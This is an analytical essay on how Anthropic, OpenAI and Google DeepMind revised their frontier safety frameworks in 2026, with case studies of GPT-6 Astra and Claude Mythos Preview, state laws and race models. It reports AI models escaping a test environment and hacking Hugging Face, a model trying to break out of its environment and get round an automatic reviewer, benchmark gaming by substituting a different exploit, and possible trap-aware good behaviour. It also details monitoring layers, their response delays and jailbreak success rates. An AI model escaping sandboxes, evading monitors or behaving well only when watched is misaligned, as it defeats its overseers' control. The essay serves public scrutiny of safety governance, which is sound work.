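The change to security affected a burden that lay further in the future. RAND grades the protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5. SL4 is roughly what a company needs to stop theft by a hostile state, and SL5 is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes SL4 only among its recommendations for all developers, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

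Anthropic defended the rewrite by quoting RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. That is a good reason not to promise SL5, but a much weaker one for dropping the promise of SL4, which is a lower standard.

Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, along with its references to cyber operations. The policy had never included a formal threshold for hacking, but it had listed it as an ability under active assessment. GovAI found no explanation for the removal and guessed that Anthropic no longer thought these risks likely to be catastrophic. Six weeks later, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, which the policy no longer covered.

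Version 3.0 kept the existing ASL-3 protections and added some new duties. Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks, and the reports cover some models it uses only internally. If the argument for proceeding rests largely on rivals creating similar risks anyway, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments.

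### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that if one careful company pauses and the others don't, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic also said that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. It could have kept the old structure by writing easy standards for the higher levels, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

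Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, said its biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause. According to GovAI, he also stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken and wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely".

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI disliked Anthropic's rewrite of its rules at first, but came to view it more favourably. They compared three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and actually paused, which it believed would let others take the lead. It could have kept the promise but used its competitor clause to avoid pausing, which would have tempted it to play down how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

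They still listed serious drawbacks. A company that has promised to pause attracts scrutiny if it releases a dangerous model, and a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A Risk Report in which the company admits high risk and then justifies the release will not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would follow Anthropic in dropping the promise without adopting the new reports. They suggested promises that Anthropic could have kept whatever its rivals did, such as minimum spending on its safety goals, and they thought it should push harder for regulation if it believed its own argument.

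Critics object, with good evidence, that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophe without adequate protection. Karnofsky and others are right that the policy included an exception in case competitors acted recklessly, but it was in a footnote, and most readers would not have taken it to be the rule.

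Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". It withdrew its promise to pause before anything had tested it, having neither trained a model that the policy forbade nor used the exception that the policy allowed. That is more honest than a quiet breach, but nobody can now rely on Anthropic's rules to make it pause.

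### A threshold rewritten four months before Anthropic met it

Anthropic kept adjusting its remaining research threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In April it clarified that this did not mean a doubling of its researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. To double the pace of progress, a company would have to achieve two years of such growth, an 81-fold gain, in one year. Doubling its researchers' output would probably produce a much smaller gain.

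The July revision narrowed the threshold. Under version 3.4, the threshold is not met if AI tools make research twice as fast as it would otherwise be but slower growth in computing power keeps overall progress at its old pace. Anthropic reasoned that progress in such a case might well continue steadily instead of speeding up, and that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The change is consistent with that purpose, but a laboratory in this position would depend on AI for half of its progress, and its staff could already be losing track of how their models are built.

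The cut-off date for Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was 15 July, a week after the revision took effect. The report, published in August, has a section on the changes to the research threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article co-written with a bot, that Anthropic concluded its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. The nonprofit evaluator METR saw the private version of the Risk Report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97.

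METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't. The estimate was 1.97 and the limit was 2, so a small change in the definition or the data could have changed the answer.

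On 2 November, Anthropic warned in its stock market listing documents that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that this evidence is hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic did not let METR publish its forecasts. It was still a cautious reading of the rule, since Anthropic could have waited for results from current models. In the listing documents, it had also told investors that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it had happened.

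Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, central records of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, better internal searches for jailbreaks, and reports on all of these with outside review. Some of this work was already under way. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks on 6 October, almost three months ahead of its target. The system was meant to match or beat everyone taking part in the company's public reward programme. A non-binding target can therefore produce real work, although Anthropic both set this one and judged whether it had been met.

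Under version 2.2, meeting roughly the same threshold would have required security against theft by states, and a pause if that security wasn't ready. Whatever its reasons, Anthropic removed those requirements in version 3.0 in February, less than nine months before it met the threshold in November.

Anthropic did slow down, but by choice. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted to secure its model weights and improve the quality of its alignment work. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, and that Anthropic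 would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The old policy might have forced a similar delay, but Anthropic now decides when its security is good enough and has not named a standard, such as SL4, that it must reach first.

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. He had himself recommended waits of 60 to 90 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the offer inadequate. If runaway self-improvement took six more generations of models, as it supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would add only 84 days in total. Amodei described the wait as a small first step that might grow, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that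 would include such limits for every company. That partly answers GovAI's complaint that Anthropic wasn't pressing for regulation. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Anthropic's smaller revisions in 2026 strengthened its policy in some places and weakened it in others. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside reviewers and to demand a review. In February it had promised that "separate internal reviewers" would examine each Risk Report, but by July it promised only to seek comprehensive internal feedback. The new weapons threshold, introduced in May, is stricter about harm because it covers weapons as destructive as COVID-19, while the old one covered only weapons far more destructive than that. However,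 a model now reaches the threshold only if it can replace a world-leading specialist, whereas before it had only to help significantly.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its rating after safeguards was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was High or lower.

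Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, abolished the Low and Medium ratings. OpenAI now rates a model's underlying ability and may deploy a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The 2023 rule also let OpenAI release a dangerous model if safeguards brought its rating down, so the change is less of a retreat than it seems. OpenAI now judges the safeguards separately instead of counting them in the rating. It released its o3 model the next day, and three months later it rated a model High for the first time.

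The rule for Critical models changed more. In 2023, OpenAI had to stop development while a model was still rated Critical after safeguards. In version 2, OpenAI promises to halt development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this lets OpenAI resume once it has specified the safeguards and controls, even if they are not yet in place. Elsewhere, OpenAI requires the safeguards to be in place during development, which is the safer reading and the one it applied to Astra.

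Version 2 also narrowed what OpenAI tracks. It dropped persuasion and made nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy and self-replication "research categories", which have no thresholds of their own. OpenAI says it tracks only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new and either immediate or impossible to undo. The test is reasonable, but measurability is an odd condition for safety rules because it lets a company set aside a danger that nobody can yet measure well.

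Another rewrite is under way at OpenAI. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rewrite began after Astra came near the Critical threshold, and that the new monitoring increases computing use by about 20%. OpenAI is accepting that expense, so it is not simply trying to make its rules cheaper. The *Financial Times* had reported a day earlier that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

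Google DeepMind's revisions have mostly added detail. Under its first framework, from May 2024, the company would choose safeguards case by case. In February 2025 it recommended a security level for each threshold, and in September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments. But in the February version it also began to describe its protections as recommendations for the industry, and warned that it might not adopt them unless other developers did. Anthropic made much the same change a year later and received far more criticism, probably because it had promised more.

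### When a rival's conduct changes the rule

All three companies have a competitor clause, but the conditions differ a good deal.

| Policy | Condition | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent | May loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 to early 2026 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, and will press the US government to act |
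| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, within limits |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | May decline to adopt its own |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its close rivals are safe | Must delay if its own safeguards fall short |

OpenAI's clause has the most safeguards against abuse. The company must rigorously confirm that the rival's release has happened, judge that lowering its own protections would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly admit that it is lowering them. It must also remain more protective than the rival, though a careless rival could still lower the standard OpenAI has to exceed.

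According to GovAI, Anthropic's old clause had the company start from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if others didn't match them. Under the current clause, the company starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others strengthen theirs, or if it is far enough ahead to do so.

The conditions make a compulsory delay unlikely. In the first scenario, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the research threshold, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it must delay until it can do the same. If a rival introduces a better safeguard at similar cost, Anthropic must also try to copy it, but doesn't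 necessarily have to delay anything.

These provisions do not require Anthropic to delay if even one careless rival is level with it. Anthropic wrote that a careful developer was likely enough to face careless rivals to justify preparing for it. By November it expected models that would cross the research threshold, so the first scenario depended on whether it had a clear lead. Amodei wrote that month that American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", which makes it hard to imagine clear evidence of such a lead. Anthropic has stated since April that it may also pause in other circumstances, and the training delay shows that it sometimes will.

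Relative standards like these are one reason outside graders score the frameworks poorly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the late 2025 study that criticised OpenAI's definition of severe harm, assessed twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

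Almost none of the companies had set numerical limits on risk or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. Their frameworks therefore depend mostly on words such as "sufficient", "significant" and "acceptable", which each company defines for itself. The scores measure only what companies wrote, and a company with a vague framework may behave well. But outsiders cannot use a vague framework to prove that a company has behaved badly, which matters once a law requires companies to keep their commitments.

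### When a published framework becomes a legal duty

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. Large developers are those that train the most computationally demanding models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for these companies, but a public finding that one had broken its safety rules could cost it much more.

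California's SB 53 still lets a developer rewrite its framework without anyone's permission, and the new version can be less strict than the old one. The developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic promises to publish sooner, on or before the day each revision takes effect. A revision like version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework would therefore be lawful as long as the developer published it and gave reasons, as Anthropic did.

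New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach but requires faster reporting of serious incidents and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they are meeting binding duties under the EU's AI Act. A signatory must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and go ahead with a model only if the risk stays within that level. It must also record how and why it changes its framework, and give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days.

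The European approach is potentially the strongest because the AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company that weakened its framework too far could breach that duty even if it fully followed the revised version. In California, a company whose framework promises little can do little and still comply with the part of the law that binds it to that framework.

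Companies can also separate their public promises from their legal ones. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties, and it describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that does not try to cover every legal obligation. The separation lets the company put ambitious promises in the policy that lawyers would otherwise discourage. But California may not be able to enforce a promise in the policy, which is the better known of the two documents, unless breaking it would make the company's public statements misleading.

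The first prominent allegation of a breach came within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group alleged that OpenAI lacked the misalignment safeguards that the company's own framework requires for large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work for long periods without human direction, that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The framework's column describing the danger does refer to hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but the column listing the required safeguards does not include that condition.

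The Midas Project's reading is more natural, because a company that wants to limit a requirement can easily state the limit in the same sentence. But OpenAI's reading explains why the requirement exists, since a model that cannot act alone for long has less opportunity to get around the company's controls. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding the condition to its framework before the release and publishing a reason. It would then have run the same model with the same safeguards, and the complaint would have had very little basis.

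## Two models held back in 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a threshold that only requires more safeguards. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a harder test of its framework, because the company is supposed to stop work when a model reaches it. GPT-6 Astra reached it in cybersecurity in summer 2026, and OpenAI slowed the model's development for several weeks before releasing it to the public. Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had no written rule for such a case, but that spring it had kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability.

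### From the first pause to release

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the runs case by case and let some resume under tighter controls. It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including part of Astra's. In this training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well.

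| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Pauses some training for two weeks | Research resumes case by case |
| 7 August | Cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | Astra work that falls short of new security controls stops |
| 18 August | Describes its new safeguards | Many Astra workloads and the largest planned training run are on hold |
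| 28 August | Restarts the largest run | Some smaller experimental runs stay on hold |
| 1 September | Confirms that Astra is Critical | Preparations for release continue |
| 3 September | Releases Astra broadly | Advanced cybersecurity uses remain restricted |

The two-week pause seems to have begun because of the break-in rather than Astra's rating, though OpenAI's explanations varied. In its August announcement, OpenAI cited both the incident and the early evidence about Astra. But the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied that any single event was decisive. He said that abilities were improving faster than researchers had expected and that several observations had shown some degree of misalignment,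 according to 杨, in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

These causes overlapped, so the episode is weaker evidence for the framework than it first appears. A company whose models have just hacked another company has good reason to slow down with or without a capability threshold. The decision of 7 August is the clearest effect of the threshold, because OpenAI stopped specific Astra work the day after concluding that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and Astra had played no part in the July break-in.

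### The evidence for the rating

Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench was OpenAI's most impressive test result but also one of its least reliable. The benchmark measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the material during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. This took skill, but the task was meant to test whether Astra could exploit the first flaw.

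OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Researchers had disclosed all of them between June and August, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI found that Astra took control of the target much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. Astra also discovered two unknown flaws during the test and used them in an attack. These results are better evidence than the perfect score, because Astra could not have memorised flaws that were unpublished at its cutoff. But all 20 flaws were in V8, so the results are weak evidence about other targets.

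In tests by Irregular, the outside laboratory that had tested GPT-5.4, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group.

OpenAI's own experts had watched Astra defeat a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular's finding can also be correct, since it tested different targets and gave the models limited budgets. OpenAI was right to give the successful attacks more weight, because a working attack proves a capability that a model given too little time may fail to show. Mowshowitz, who criticised much else about the release, agreed with the Critical rating.

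### What "halt further development" stopped

OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, which Forlini describes as a commitment to pause. OpenAI's response was narrower than that, since it stopped only the Astra work that did not meet the new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* described this more accurately, reporting that the company would "slow down development" until the right safeguards were in place.

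On 18 August, OpenAI had yet to move many Astra workloads to more secure computing environments. It continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products. OpenAI said it was using the smaller runs to study how its models behaved, check its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment before restarting the largest run.

This is a fair defence of some of the work. A company can't test a dangerous model, or train it to refuse hacking requests, without running it, so a complete halt would block the work needed to lift it. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment research into the secure environments first. But the defence doesn't cover training meant mainly to make a model more capable, and OpenAI did not announce how much of the continuing work was of each kind.

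On 1 September, four days after restarting the largest run, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. If the duty to halt begins only when the company confirms the rating, OpenAI never had to stop anything, because by then it considered its safeguards specified. OpenAI didn't use this reading, and started restricting Astra when it only suspected that the model was Critical. The framework supports that approach, since it also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI *forecasts* will reach Critical. But a less careful company could delay confirmation until its safeguards were ready, then report that it had never needed to halt. OpenAI could prevent this by requiring a halt as soon as it cannot rule out the rating.

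Mowshowitz doubted that the pause had achieved much. Soon after Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed that it had been training a new internal model since 28 August, when the large run restarted, and that the model's benchmark results were the best the company had seen. Mowshowitz inferred that OpenAI had set thousands of copies of this model to work within days, before anyone could have known whether it was aligned. He argued that a pause of a few weeks would make little difference if a few days of training could produce a model well ahead of Astra.

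He is right that the pause gained little time. But it also changed the conditions under which the next model was trained. According to OpenAI, the large run restarted only after new safety and security requirements were in place, and those would have been harder to introduce during the run. Their value depends on whether they were strict enough, and the framework gives outsiders very little information to judge that.

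### The missing Critical standard

OpenAI's framework lists security measures required for a High model, including layered defences, strict limits on who can access the model, staff on call at all hours, and regular external audits. It gives no such list for a Critical model, stating only that the security approach must withstand both malicious people and misaligned models.

OpenAI had planned to fill this gap, though it made no promise. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework" before any model reached Critical. But when it confirmed Astra's rating, it was still directing readers to the 2025 version.

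OpenAI did publish a good deal about its new controls before it restarted the large run. On 7 August, it listed isolated test environments, limits on network access and tools, encryption, and monitoring. The 18 August announcement added more specific requirements, such as preventing an attacker or model that broke into one workload from reaching the internet or other internal networks from there, and continuing to test those barriers with simulated attacks.

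These lists are the best argument that OpenAI obeyed its rule. The framework requires OpenAI to have "specified" safeguards, and the company had publicly specified many of them ten days before the run restarted. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish them, so the company may also have had a fuller internal standard.

The public had no way to tell whether the controls were sufficient. OpenAI named the kinds of protection it wanted but did not specify how well they had to work, such as what share of simulated break-ins the barriers must stop or how often the monitors may miss an attack. A Critical standard should contain conditions like these, because without them "the safeguards meet the standard" means only that OpenAI is satisfied with its safeguards.

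On 28 September, a month after the work resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It offered initial guidelines and described full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal the company was still working towards. A framework to formalise these practices was still in preparation.

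OpenAI may have written such documentation for the August restart without publishing it. Even so, it was proposing a general requirement for documentation that its published rules had not required for the largest run it had ever paused.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's approach to the whole life of a model, with separate protections for research, internal use and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI was by then monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools. This is real progress since July. But the document was published nearly twelve weeks after the run restarted, so it could not have been the public condition for restarting it.

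### How strong the safeguards were

Before release, a model rated Critical also needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI had to address the danger that criminals might use Astra to attack computer systems and the danger that Astra might attack such systems without anyone asking it to. Most of the published evidence compares Astra with Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
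|---|---|---|
| Refuses a forbidden hacking request in jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tries to break into surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% | Never |
| Tries to get around an automatic reviewer that has blocked an action | 5.3% | Never |
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,000 simulated coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |

The refusal rate means that 8.5% of the jailbreak attempts succeeded against Astra, about a fifth of the rate for Sol. That is a large improvement, though it would not stop a persistent attacker by itself. If every attempt had the same independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once in eight tries:

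1 − 0.915^8 ≈ 0.51

Real attempts are not independent, since a trick that fails once will often fail again, and repeated attempts can draw attention to the account. OpenAI also uses filters to check requests and answers, but its model-only jailbreak tests leave out these filters. However, the comparison with Sol probably makes Astra look better than it should. According to the system card, OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. But half the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had learned to recognise them.

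Monitoring is the second layer of protection. Software inspects Astra's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine Astra's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. The increase in OpenAI's total computing is smaller. If the monitored models accounted for half of that total, it would rise by 10%, which is still substantial. OpenAI extended a similar system to customers who use Astra with tools.

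During training and testing, OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, or they must pause the work. A model could therefore continue for up to an hour, a long time for one that can break into a browser unaided. The version for customers can stop suspicious activity automatically. OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, which makes this layer less dependable.

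OpenAI took the two results of "never" in the table as signs that Astra was better aligned. Mowshowitz found them alarming, because one would also expect a sudden drop to zero from a model that recognises a trap and misbehaves only when it is unlikely to be caught. A fall of half to three-quarters would have reassured him more.

Mowshowitz counts Astra's perfect behaviour in the staged tests against it because the model improved much less in the simulation of ordinary coding work, where the temptation was less obvious. There it still drew about half as many serious flags as Sol. A rule that treated both good and bad scores as evidence of danger would be useless, but his argument depends on the difference between these two results. The tests measure different kinds of misbehaviour, so the difference doesn't prove that Astra was pretending, but the simulation is probably a better guide to how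 much it had improved. OpenAI moved closer to this view on 9 September, six days after the release, when it added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in every setting.

In addition to these layers, OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with plans to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a version that refuses a wider range of requests. The company warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. The public therefore received a restricted form of the model that OpenAI had rated Critical, but the restrictions have to hold against everyone who tries to get past them.

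### Who approved the release

Under the framework, OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without the group. The board can reverse a decision. This arrangement gives one person more power than the Pentagon's senior review does.

In its announcements of 1 and 3 September, OpenAI said only that it believed its safeguards were sufficient. It did not name the person who approved Astra's release or disclose what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone in the process objected.

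The government was involved but did not act as a gatekeeper. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra. Officials were then still working out how to evaluate models before release. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said the company had completed its standard testing with the government, which had asked for no changes. Mowshowitz doubted that the government's testers understood what they were examining.

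OpenAI was able to release the model two days after its rating was confirmed partly because it had started strengthening the safeguards weeks earlier, as its framework requires when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. A longer wait between the two announcements would not necessarily have made anyone safer, though the short gap looks hasty.

The timing of the tests is a better reason for concern. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. In the same post, it said that a new wave of automated attacks on those safeguards was still in progress. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the company had carried out new rounds of these attacks to validate its improvements. The tests were finished, or at least well advanced, by the time the public got the model. But a bad result would have forced OpenAI to publicly retract a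 conclusion it had already announced, shortly before launch.

### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

Anthropic had faced a similar problem in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview turned out to be much better at hacking than the company's earlier models. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

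The research group Epoch AI later examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Anthropic therefore had good grounds for caution, even if some of the alarm about the model went further than the evidence.

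Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to restrict Mythos Preview. The policy had no threshold for hacking before or after the February rewrite, so the rewrite did not remove a rule that would have stopped the model. The policy's two compulsory delays did not apply either, because both concern models that cross the research threshold, and Anthropic did not announce that it had met that threshold until November. The company's separate legal compliance framework could in principle have imposed some duty.

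On 9 June, about two months after the restriction, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Axios described Fable 5 as a safer version of Mythos. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the launch.

Anthropic's method was similar to the one OpenAI used when it released Astra three months later. Both companies gave the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of defenders and put extra safeguards around what everyone else could use. The main difference was that OpenAI also stopped some of its training, whereas Anthropic restricted who could use a finished model. Axios thought that OpenAI might be the first leading laboratory to commit to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risks.

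Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public on its own judgement, and did so for longer than OpenAI withheld GPT-6 Astra under a written threshold. OpenAI released Astra broadly less than four weeks after first suspecting that it was Critical. The comparison is rough because the two periods start at different stages, and Anthropic was already supplying its model to selected customers while OpenAI was still preparing Astra for launch. But it shows that a written threshold does not necessarily produce more restraint than a company's own judgement.

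A written rule has the advantage that outsiders can use it to criticise the company. OpenAI had committed to halting development, so people could ask which work had stopped, when the standard was ready and why the largest run restarted before the rating was final. Anthropic had set no conditions for restricting Mythos Preview or for ending the restriction, so outsiders had no rule to hold it to.

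## What competition does to a gate, and a case where a numerical standard governed

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a powerful model in 2026, while their rivals were free to carry on. Such restraint is hard to maintain because even a developer that wants everyone to wait may do better by going first.

### Why each developer gains by moving first

Suppose companies A and B each have a model ready before its safeguards are. The market is worth 100. They split it equally if they release together, but a company that releases alone takes 90 and leaves 10 for the other. Each release without safeguards has a 20% chance of causing an accident, which would cost each company 100 because customers and governments would turn against the industry. If both release without safeguards, the chance of an accident rises to 36% (1 − 0.8²). The table gives each company's average result.

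| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 50, B 50 | A −10, B 70 |
| **A releases now** | A 70, B −10 | A 14, B 14 |

Both companies do better if they both wait, which gets them 50 each, than if they both release, which gets them 14 each. But if B waits, A gets 70 by releasing and 50 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 14 by releasing and loses 10 by waiting. A therefore does better by releasing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice, so both release. The table also leaves out losses to the public. If an accident costs the public 1,000, the two early releases cost it 360 on average.

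A regulator can make waiting the better choice, whatever the rival does, by imposing a penalty of more than 24 for releasing early. A company's own promise can have the same effect, but only if the company would lose that much in customers, staff or reputation by breaking it. The companies would also wait without any gate if they thought each of them would lose more than 250 in an accident, so a developer's private view of the danger matters a good deal.

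### A race with more than two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and its ability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team with the highest value of ability minus s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

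A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is called "enmity". When enmity is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take n equally careful teams that don't know anyone's ability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

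se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum ability of 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and half of all races end in disaster. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for some other cases:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum ability | Nobody's ability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's ability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
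| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A race usually becomes more dangerous when there are more teams or more enmity between them. It becomes less dangerous when ability matters more, because a team then gains less by skimping on safety. Surprisingly, the danger rises when teams know more about their own and their rivals' abilities, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry.

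When everyone's ability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. A leader that is ahead by 0.2, at an enmity of 1, therefore adopts a safety level of only 0.2. Anthropic's current policy follows much the same logic, since one of its two compulsory delays applies only if the company has a clear lead.

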